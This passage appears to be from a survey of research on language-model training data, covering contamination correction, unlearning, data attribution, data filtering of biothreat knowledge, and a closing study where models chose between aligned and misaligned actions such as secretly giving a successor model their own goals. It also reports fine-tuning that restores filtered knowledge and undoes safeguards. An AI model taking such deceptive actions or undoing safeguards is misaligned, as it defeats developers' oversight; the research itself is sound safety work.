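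The standard model never trained on any of the texts, so running the same test on it shows how much of the result could be due to chance. For book passages with one copy, the standard 8-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.522, compared with 0.539 for the perturbed model. The random draw had evidently picked slightly easier passages for insertion, so about half of the perturbed model's apparent success wasn't due to training on them.

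It might be better to compare each text's likelihood between the twins, as Kuditipudi and colleagues did with Pythia. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on three sets of test questions in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. With one copy in the training data, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.56. The Pythia test combined many thousands of texts, but comparing even well-matched twins does little to show whether a model was trained on one particular text that appeared only once.

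Shilov and colleagues detected passages with ten copies far more easily than the simplest method detects texts with 16 copies in the 1-billion-parameter Hubble model. Their reference model may have helped, but they also inserted the passages during a short additional round of training, with little other text to dilute them. Such an experiment can show which alterations matter, but it probably overstates how much a model would retain from a long training run.

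### Correcting inflated test scores

The 2026 study used the Hubble twins for a practical purpose, which was to estimate how well a contaminated model would have scored without contamination. The standard model's score serves as the correct answer. Suppose that a model would get 54 percent of questions right, about the level of the larger Hubble model on MMLU, and that 30 percent of the questions were in its training data many times. If it now gets all of those right, its score rises to

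0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 100 = 67.8 percent

which is almost 14 points too high.

The proposed remedy is to insert some test questions on purpose, at known rates, and use them to learn what memorized questions look like in that model. The developer can then estimate the probability m that any other question was in the training data. Another model's performance gives an estimate q of the probability that the developer's model would have answered correctly without contamination. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score for the question is

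m × q + (1 − m) × y

For a right answer with m = 0.8 and q = 0.4, this gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. A developer would average these values over all questions.

The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for simulated tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30 percent of them contaminated.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, 1 copy | 1.8 | 2.3 |
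| Random questions, 16 copies | 6.4 | 1.4 |
| Random questions, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Hard questions, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 15.4 |

With one copy, the correction slightly increases the error, though the error is small to begin with. With more copies, it removes most of the error if contamination is random. It leaves a large error if the contaminated questions are unusually hard, because the estimate of q is least reliable for those questions.

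A simpler correction, which only gives less weight to questions that look memorized, needed just ten inserted examples for calibration. Inserting Wikipedia passages instead of test questions often worked almost as well, so a developer wouldn't have to prepare for every future test.

The simulation leaves out one source of error, which is that the Hubble twins sometimes give different answers to questions neither of them trained on. Wei, Li and colleagues took the answers to uncontaminated questions from the standard model. They reasoned that a developer has only one model and needs to correct only for contamination. The errors in the table are therefore those of the correction itself, and comparing the twins' scores directly would be noisier.

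### Removing memorized text after training

Unlearning means changing a trained model to remove its memory of certain training text while leaving it otherwise the same. The target is the likelihood that a twin model, which never trained on the text, assigns to it. If the changed model assigns a higher likelihood, it still retains some of the text. If it assigns a much lower one, the method has damaged its ability to predict ordinary text of that kind.

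Wei and colleagues tested three methods on the 8-billion-parameter perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used half of the book passages and biographies with 256 copies as targets, and the other half to check whether the methods left them unaffected. They also tested omitted texts. Ideally, the resulting model would match the standard model on the targets and the original perturbed model on everything else.

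None of the three methods achieved this at any of the settings tested. They all moved the model towards the standard one on the targets, but they also damaged its performance on the texts it should have kept. SatImp, which retrains all the weights, was the most precise. The general pattern was the same when the methods were given the texts to be kept as examples of what to preserve, although the other two methods, RMU and RR, did worse with these examples.

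The ideal is slightly too strict for the biographies, because the standard model never trained on any of them and so never learned their template. A model retrained without the target half would have learned the template from the other half, and would predict the targets somewhat better than the standard model does. But this doesn't explain why the methods also damaged the biographies they were supposed to spare.

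In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) offer a reason why removal is so difficult. They trained small models on about 16 million tokens of simple children's stories. In one version, 100 ordinary stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the repeated stories had random strings of tokens attached. They then tried to remove the memorized material by disabling the neurons that seemed responsible for it. With the random strings, one method worked well and did little damage to the model's other predictions. The ordinary stories were harder to remove, and removing them did more damage.

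They conclude that a model memorizes natural text with many of the components it uses for language in general. Tests with random strings, which are common in this field, can therefore make unlearning look easier than it is. Eichin and colleagues succeeded with natural text in Pythia, but they didn't test their method on other memorized sequences, so the question remains open.

Ghosal and colleagues propose to isolate memorization during training by giving each repeated text its own set of neurons, which are inactive for other texts. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, disabling these neurons after training closed more than half of the gap in prediction error between repeated and new stories. General performance matched that of ordinary training. The method requires the developer to identify repeated texts in advance, although it tolerated errors in up to 10 percent of the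 labels marking them.

### Inserting text into existing checkpoints

Training a new suite takes a lot of compute. Hubble used about 200,000 GPU-hours in total, and a single 8-billion-parameter run on the smaller corpus took 7,620. Continuing to train a released checkpoint with the chosen text added takes less. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) did this with Pythia and found that models recover inserted sequences more often with more exposures, and that a few exposures are not enough for word-for-word memorization.

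This design also lets researchers insert the same sequence at different checkpoints and, as a control, continue training from the same checkpoint without it. It is less suited to studying long-term forgetting, which would require continuing for most of a full training run.

### The same copies in a different training format

A copy count describes how often a text occurs but not how the model trains on it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models to test whether the training method matters. One trained in the usual way, predicting each token from the ones before it. The other trained partly on documents with a section moved from the middle to the end, so that it learned to fill gaps, as code assistants often need to do.

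Both models trained on about 103 billion tokens, 95 percent from the web and 5 percent from books. The researchers divided the book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810, and each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times in training. They balanced the groups by how well an earlier model, trained only on the web text, could predict the excerpts. For the fill-in model, they split the copies of each excerpt at different points.

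They then gave both models 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 32 tokens exactly. They counted a passage as recovered if this probability was at least 0.1 percent, which corresponds to an average of about 81 percent per token (0.001^(1/32)). The usual model recovered 3,279 passages (about 1.0 percent of those tested), and the fill-in model recovered 2,230 (about 0.7 percent).

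At 128 exposures, the order reversed and the fill-in model recovered more than the usual model. The fill-in model's recovery rate rose roughly linearly with the number of exposures, while the usual model's rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The longer the passage, the more exposures the fill-in model needed to overtake the usual model. The fill-in model also did slightly better overall when partial matches counted.

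von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that exact copies in the usual format keep reinforcing one sequence of predictions, while differently divided copies spread the learning over many partial ones. This resembles the Hubble result with biographies, where paraphrases weakened the model's hold on the exact context but made the facts available from other prompts. A developer therefore can't read the risk from the number of copies alone. However, there is only one model per format, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

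### What limits the results

Hubble also has only one run for each core condition, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with another seed. The separate copyright, privacy and test models gave results that matched those of the full perturbed model, which is some reassurance, but they were trained only at the smaller model size and on the smaller corpus.

The inserted texts are also more regular than real duplicates, since they are mostly exact copies, spread evenly through training and never split between two sequences. Hubble's copy counts therefore aren't directly comparable to counts from a web corpus, where near-copies and quotations add an unknown amount of repetition.

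The models and corpora are small by current standards. Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble corpus. If memorization depended only on a text's share of the corpus, 16 copies in the larger Hubble corpus would correspond to 480 in Llama 3's. But larger models memorize from fewer copies, and no experiment has yet measured the combined effect of model size and corpus size at that scale.

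## Tracing outputs back to training data

The insertion experiments start from a text and measure its effect on the model, while data attribution starts from an output, such as a wrong birthplace, and estimates how much particular training examples contributed to it. Researchers judge these estimates against how the output would change if the model were retrained without those examples.

### The effect of removing an example

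Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight, which is 1 if the model trains on it and 0 if not. Let f be a measurement on the resulting model, such as its loss on one answer. The effect of removing example i is

f(1, …, 0, …, 1) − f(1, …, 1)

with the 0 in position i. If the loss is 1.2 for the original model and 1.5 for a model trained without the example, the effect is 0.3, so the example helped the model give that answer.

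Directly measuring how a training example affects a model's output requires retraining the model without that example. Doing this for every example used to train a single Pythia model would take about 146 million runs. Even a small test in *LoRIF* (2026), with 50 examples and the smallest GPT-2 model, took 2,550 runs because it repeated every removal with 50 seeds.

The repeats matter because two runs on the same data can give different answers. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction into two parts:

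expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

No attribution method can reduce the second part, because the data doesn't cause it. Fixing the starting weights and data order removes it, but the question is then about one particular model rather than the training recipe in general.

Removing examples one at a time also misses the combined effect of a group, such as ten documents that state the same fact.

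### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a removal from the finished model alone. For a training example z and a query q (the output to be explained), the score is

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(z)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how steeply the training loss curves around the finished weights. The calculation has three steps:

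1. Training on z pulled the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on z. The gradient g(z) gives the direction and strength of that pull, which would be missing without z.
2. The rest of the data holds the weights in place, most firmly where the loss curves steeply. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the missing pull into an estimated shift in the weights.
3. The gradient g(q) turns this shift into a change in the loss on the query.

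A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on q. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated size of the change.

Suppose a model has two weights and a query has the gradient (2, 1). The loss has a curvature of 1 for the first weight and 4 for the second. The gradients in the table are invented.

| Document | Gradient | Plain product | With curvature | Cosine |
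|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | (1, 3) | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 2×1÷1 + 1×3÷4 = 2.75 | 0.71 |
| B, short | (3, −2) | 2×3 − 1×2 = 4 | 2×3÷1 − 1×2÷4 = 5.5 | 0.50 |
| C, long | (10, −12) | 2×10 − 1×12 = 8 | 2×10÷1 − 1×12÷4 = 17 | 0.23 |

The plain product, multiplied by the learning rate and negated, gives the change in the query's loss after one training step on A. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step moves the weights by (−0.01, −0.03), which changes the query's loss by 2 × (−0.01) + 1 × (−0.03) = −0.05.

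Accounting for curvature reverses the order of A and B, because A's gradient is mainly on the second weight, which the other data constrains more tightly. C scores highest on both products only because its gradient is large, which is common for long documents. The cosine divides the plain product by the lengths of the two gradients, so it compares only their directions and ranks C last.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, so practical methods approximate it. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC build it from smaller matrices for each layer. TrackStar compresses the gradients and uses the correlations between them. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the theory also assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far.

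### Gradient products across checkpoints

TracIn, a method from 2020, leaves out the curvature and adds up plain products over several checkpoints:

score(z, q) = sum over checkpoints c of η_c × [g_c(q) · g_c(z)]

where η_c is the learning rate at checkpoint c. In the example, document A contributes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 at an early checkpoint. Suppose that the model later predicts both texts well, so that the gradients shrink to (0.5, 0.2) for the query and (0.1, 0.1) for A, and that the learning rate falls to 0.001. The product is then 0.07 and the contribution only 0.00007. A method that used only the last checkpoint would miss nearly all of A's effect. Eichin and colleagues' decomposition of memorization uses a similar product for a single simulated step.

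The sum leaves out how later updates change the effect of earlier ones. MAGIC accounts for this by calculating the derivative of the query's loss through every step of training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes the compute required as comparable to that of training itself. SOURCE uses less compute by dividing the run into a few segments and approximating the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

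### Searching the corpus for matching text

OLMoTrace, a gradient-free tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's response that also occur word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025).

The search uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. If the corpus were just "snow fell on the old bridge", the list would begin with "bridge", "fell on the old bridge" and "old bridge". If the model writes "fell on the new road", that phrase would sit just before "fell on the old bridge" in the list. The longest match is always at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, so a single lookup finds "fell on the". The tool runs this lookup from every position in the response in parallel and drops matches that lie inside longer ones.

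Most of the remaining matches are ordinary phrases, so the tool ranks them by

span probability = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t_k)

where p(t) is the share of token t in the training data. Long passages with rare words have the lowest values. The tool keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the response, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and sorts them with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. For responses averaging 458 tokens, searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took about 4.5 seconds.

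Liu and colleagues did not test the matches by retraining, and they warn users not to read them as causes of the output. In one of their examples, a model correctly calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line of arithmetic appears in its training data, but the model might have got it right without having seen that line. Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source of longer code passages after their variables were renamed.

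### What open suites contribute

All these methods need the training data, which most commercial developers keep private. With Pythia, researchers have the data and also know when the model trained on each text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used this timing to sample sequences from the batches between successive checkpoints of six Pythia models trained on deduplicated data, and estimated the sequences' influence without retraining the models.

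Methods that follow the training run also need checkpoints. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) present EleutherAI's open-source attribution software, which includes MAGIC, SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. They note that for models released only in finished form, such as Llama, MAGIC and SOURCE work only on fine-tuning that researchers do themselves. Even Pythia's checkpoints can be too far apart. For *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which traces attention heads back to training data, researchers retrained the four smallest Pythia sizes and saved checkpoints more often.

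A suite may also include a model that never trained on the text in question. If this model is otherwise similar to the one that did, its behaviour can be used to check an attribution score.

### How well the scores predict retraining

A common way to check attribution scores is to retrain the model many times, leaving out a different random group of training examples each time. Researchers add up the scores of the examples in each group to predict how much the loss will change without them. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and about 0 if the scores have no predictive value.

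Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to compare four methods on 50 queries.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | a few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | one checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | one checkpoint, compressed gradients | 0.18 |

The methods that need the least compute and scale best to large corpora were the least accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom got a similar result for MAGIC when they removed random 1 percent subsets from the fine-tuning data of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The correlation was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

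Attribution can also pass a simpler test, in which researchers remove only the highest-scoring data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter open model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) ran this kind of test on Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but with fine-tuning sets of only 2,000 and 10,700 texts.

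These tests all concern fine-tuning, and full training runs are harder to trace. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. When MAGIC was applied to all 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter run, the calculation for 45 percent of the text blocks produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Capping the numbers during the calculation gave finite scores, but the LDS was only about 0.2. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps in a 152-million-parameter model.

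Even the accurate scores applied to only one training run. Changing the seed, batch size or optimizer produced an almost unrelated ranking of the same blocks, with correlations of at most 0.09 between runs. Patterns for whole types of text did carry over. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the training data overall. An attribution score for a single document may therefore be correct for a released model but poorly predict the document's effect in another run.

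### Tracing facts in a full pretraining corpus

In the largest of these gradient-based studies, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a version of C4 with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then used TrackStar to score every passage for about 5,400 factual queries. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

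They evaluated the results with two measures. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) measures how high the first passage that states the fact appears in the ranking. It is 1 if that passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The other measure is how much one extra training step on a retrieved passage raises the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | MRR | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
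|---|---|---|
| BM25 word search | 0.687 | 0.83 |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 |

Word search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved. The gap between the first two gradient methods shows how much large gradients distort the plain product.

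Chang and colleagues did not retrain the model without these passages, because that would have taken too much compute. Their substitute measures the effect of an additional exposure at the end of training, not of removing the original one. It also favours gradient methods, since a gradient product estimates the effect of one more training step. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) compares a similar one-step test with retraining and defends it as an efficient substitute.

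### Resemblance and causation

The main objection to attribution is that high-scoring texts often resemble the output without having caused it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found clear examples of this with *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that includes Pythia-1B. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and tested whether attribution could find them. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one. LESS, a gradient-based method, scored 0.704 with Pythia-1B. When the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, its score fell to 0.515 because it flagged many of the refusals too. WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, stayed at about 0.82.

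Attribution methods can also look worse than they are because, in many tests of fact tracing, the query and the right document share their wording, which favors word search. Jiao and colleagues reduced this overlap by replacing names in the supporting documents, for example Microsoft with Google. LESS, an attribution method, then found 50 percent of the supporting documents for Pythia-1B within its top 50 results, while BM25, a word search method, found 31 percent. They also retrained models after removing some of the data. Removing the 30 examples that LESS rated most unsafe made the models safer, and removing the documents that attribution methods ranked highest changed the models' factual answers the most.

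A text can also contribute to an answer without stating it. Many of the passages TrackStar found mention only one of the two names in a fact, or a similar name. They may teach the model which answers are common, such as "English" for a question about someone's language.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once with all the data and once without sentences that had a chosen property. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right and checked whether influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property for questions like "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did in that model, but the figure was higher in models trained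 on less data. Many of the other high-scoring sentences had related grammar, like "the boy hurt his knee". According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) found that removing the most influential of these indirect examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, which suggests that such sentences matter. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

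Facts were harder to trace. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. Removing the sentences with both names from the training data often didn't remove the fact. The model trained on the full data reproduced about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested. The model trained without those sentences failed on 261 of these but reproduced roughly 160 others.

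Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice format, in which removing one fact can also remove a tempting wrong answer to another question. The two models also saw their training data in different orders, and each was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the gains and losses. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences. The roughly 400 facts that survived show that a sentence stating a fact isn't always necessary for the answer, but given these limitations, they don't prove that the model learned those facts indirectly.

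### Inserted text as a known answer

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by teaching the model something it could have learned from only one place. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function. A good attribution method should rank the documents that teach a fact above all others.

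Most gradient methods failed this test. TRAK, a method related to TrackStar, found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10 percent when each had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. Word search did well throughout because the invented names appear only in the right documents, which makes the test easy for any method that compares words.

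Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss function. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

When the model assigns a token a probability of 0.99, the token's gradient is only 1 percent of its log-odds gradient. The words from which the model learned the fact then contribute very little, and averaging over the whole document reduces their contribution further. Using the log-odds gradient and only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

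The change of loss also helped in a retraining test with real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8 percent with the original loss and by 40 percent with the new one. Some apparent cases of mere resemblance therefore came from errors in the scoring method, which researchers can correct.

Randomly inserted text would allow a similar test on a full training run. Suppose a Hubble model can output the identification code of a person whose biography has 16 copies in the training data. The code is random, so those copies are its only source, and a good attribution method should rank the 16 sequences containing them above all others. Other people's biographies share the same template, so their scores would show whether the method scores text highly just for being similar. Questions about people whose biographies the developers left out would show how high the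 scores get when the training data contains no source. Wei and colleagues suggest using the insertions to test membership inference and unlearning, and the same records could be used to test attribution.

Such a test shows whether a method finds the source, but not whether it correctly estimates the source's effect. Removing one of the 16 copies would probably change little. The standard twin can't be used to check the estimate, because it was trained without any of the inserted texts and so shows only their combined effect.

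### Why a deduplicated twin is not enough

Suppose an attribution method predicts that removing one news report from a Pythia model's training data would lower the probability of an answer from 0.30 to 0.25, and the model's deduplicated twin gives that answer a probability of exactly 0.25. This match would not be evidence for the method. Deduplication normally keeps one copy of each text, so the twin probably trained on the report too, perhaps twice. The two models' training data also differs in many other documents, any of which could have changed the probability.

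The standard model and its twin were trained on data in different orders. If the results from MathaMAGICal hold for larger models, a document's influence in one run is almost unrelated to its influence in a run with another order. Even a perfect method's scores for the standard model could then look wrong when compared with the twin.

The pair could at most test predictions about large groups, such as whether the summed scores of all the removed copies predict which answers differ most between the two models. Even that would be difficult, because deduplication removed 38 percent of the corpus, while Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effects of removing 1 percent. To check the score of a single document, researchers need a run that leaves out only that document and keeps the data order and starting weights the same.

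## Retraining on changed data to answer safety questions

Researchers can find out what a particular kind of text does to a model by changing only that text, retraining and comparing the result with the original run. The new run can start from a saved checkpoint or from scratch. Starting from a checkpoint takes less compute and keeps everything before that point identical, but by then the model has already learned from the original data. Testing whether a data change prevents a model from learning something therefore requires training from scratch.

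### Swapping pronouns late in training

Biderman and colleagues used checkpoints to study gender bias in Pythia. They repeated the last 7 percent of training (21 billion tokens, or about 10,000 steps) for the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They kept the same text in the same order but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this over the last 21 percent of training.

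They used two tests of bias. In WinoBias, the model chooses a pronoun for a person with a given occupation, and the score is how often it chooses the stereotyped one. CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences, and the score is how often the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

On WinoBias, the altered runs made fewer stereotyped choices at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from choosing the stereotyped pronoun more often to choosing the other one more often. CrowS-Pairs scores also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which were more biased to begin with. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, hardly changed.

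Each altered run shares its starting weights and data order with the released model, so the pronouns are the only intended difference. The measurements are weaker than the design because neither test was made for models that predict the next token, and the CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated so much that Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable. Preferring the less stereotyped pronoun also isn't the same as being neutral. The team changed the pronouns at the very end of training and did not train on normal text afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original bias would return.

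### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. The models used the architecture of Pythia 6.9B and trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This removed 8.42 percent of documents in the main part of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final part. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final part and removed about half of them. The filtered models trained on a little repeated text to reach the same number of tokens.

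To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of these questions right, so they excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that didn't show the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general abilities were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

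The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text over about 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

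Filtered models still did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented models from using information in the prompt this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer supplied.

The comparison supports a causal claim about the filter as a whole, not about the hazardous documents alone. A word list also catches much harmless text about biology, so the models could have lost useful background along with the hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect.

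### How much training restores what a filter removed

The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning are only 0.055 percent of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, because WMDP and its datasets reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

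Studies from 2026 suggest that filtering training data delays an ability more than it prevents it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed learning of medical text as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute, and the effect grew with model size. But Marosi and Antal (2026) point out in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that fine-tuning restored performance to the level of unfiltered models with less than 0.2 percent of the original number of training tokens, and this share fell as models grew.

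Marosi and Antal studied the same problem with skills that are easier to isolate, such as responding to check in chess. They left the relevant moves in the text but did not train the model to predict some or all of them. For chess, a simple formula described the result:

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here f is the share of the skill's examples that the model trains on, and the odds are the odds of a correct response. The formula compares models that predict all other text equally well. Suppose a model trained on every example is right 90 percent of the time (odds of 9), and one trained on none is right 50 percent of the time (odds of 1). If a filter removes 90 percent of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so the model is right 64 percent of the time. Even a small leak in a filter can therefore raise the model's accuracy substantially.

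The formula also worked for a 7-billion-parameter language model's answers to questions about capital cities, but it was much less accurate for several other skills unless the researchers fitted it to each one.

Once the missing chess examples were restored, the most advanced models reached the target with less than 1 percent of the tokens required from scratch, or up to 7.5 percent counting the steps needed to restart the optimizer. Learning an equally difficult control rule with scrambled moves took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as this, so most of the saving was specific to the withheld skill. A 7-billion-parameter model whose corpus had kept only 3 percent of its text on the programming language Rust also regained the skill with a small fraction of the data required from scratch.

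These results seem to conflict with the durability of the filtered biology models, but the experiments differ. Rust resembles other programming languages that the model did learn, while detailed facts about a virus may have no such substitute. Marosi and Antal resumed training on the general mixture, while O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on a narrow collection of papers. Neither study shows how many tokens would fully restore the biology knowledge.

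*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes a closer biological comparison, using 3-billion-parameter models of protein sequences instead of text. The rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements of viral proteins was 0.116 lower for the filtered model than for the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on a mixture of data reduced the gap to 0.063, which was no longer statistically significant. When researchers first trained the filtered model on the withheld data, no measurable gap remained.

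A developer could try to make relearning harder by also training the model to suppress the unwanted knowledge. *DETER* (2026) combines this with filtering and reports that the combination worked better than suppression alone in a 113-million-parameter model. But its tests used ordinary medical knowledge and models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so they don't show that the method works for hazardous knowledge or in larger models.

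A model may also work out an ability from text that the filter was right to approve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved problem. The chess experiments show that it can happen with a simple skill. Models trained only on games without checks gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played in 65 to 68 percent of test games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on all games. The missing examples still mattered, because the models trained without checks were much worse at avoiding illegal replies.

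### Training on text about AI behaviour

Filtering facts is different from filtering text that might influence how a model behaves. Some researchers worry that stories and research papers about dangerous AI teach models to act the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters:

- The unfiltered model used the baseline from *Deep Ignorance*, followed by a further 50 billion tokens of training.
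- The filtered model trained without most text about AI. The filter removed 9.3 percent of documents in the main phase, and repeats of the remaining documents took their place.
- Two more models trained on unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total. In one, the documents described AI systems that chose a harmful or deceptive action. In the other, the systems considered such actions but chose to behave as their developers intended.

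The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers would want, such as secretly giving a successor model one's own goals. The researchers generated artificial documents about scenarios similar to those in the 2,671 questions based on articles and interviews, but not for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any training as an assistant.

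| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect. This effect extended to the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, so the model had not just memorized answers to particular scenarios. But a language model wrote both sets of questions and all the added documents, and they cover similar dilemmas. The textbook questions therefore test new scenarios more than new kinds of behaviour.

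The evidence that bad examples make a model behave badly is much weaker. The researchers presented the two options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned one 50 percent of the time. The score of 51 percent is practically the same as guessing, and the score on textbook questions did not increase. The filtered model provides better evidence of harm from ordinary text about AI, but its filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion. To isolate the effect of negative portrayals, researchers would have to remove only those.

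Developers turn base models like these into assistants through post-training, which uses example conversations and feedback on responses. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, and the benefit of training on documents about aligned AI persisted. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model trained with those documents did so 9 percent of the time.

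Post-training reversed the harm. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that unwanted behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that is already familiar with it. But when they added the documents only late in training, the increase in misaligned choices persisted after post-training.

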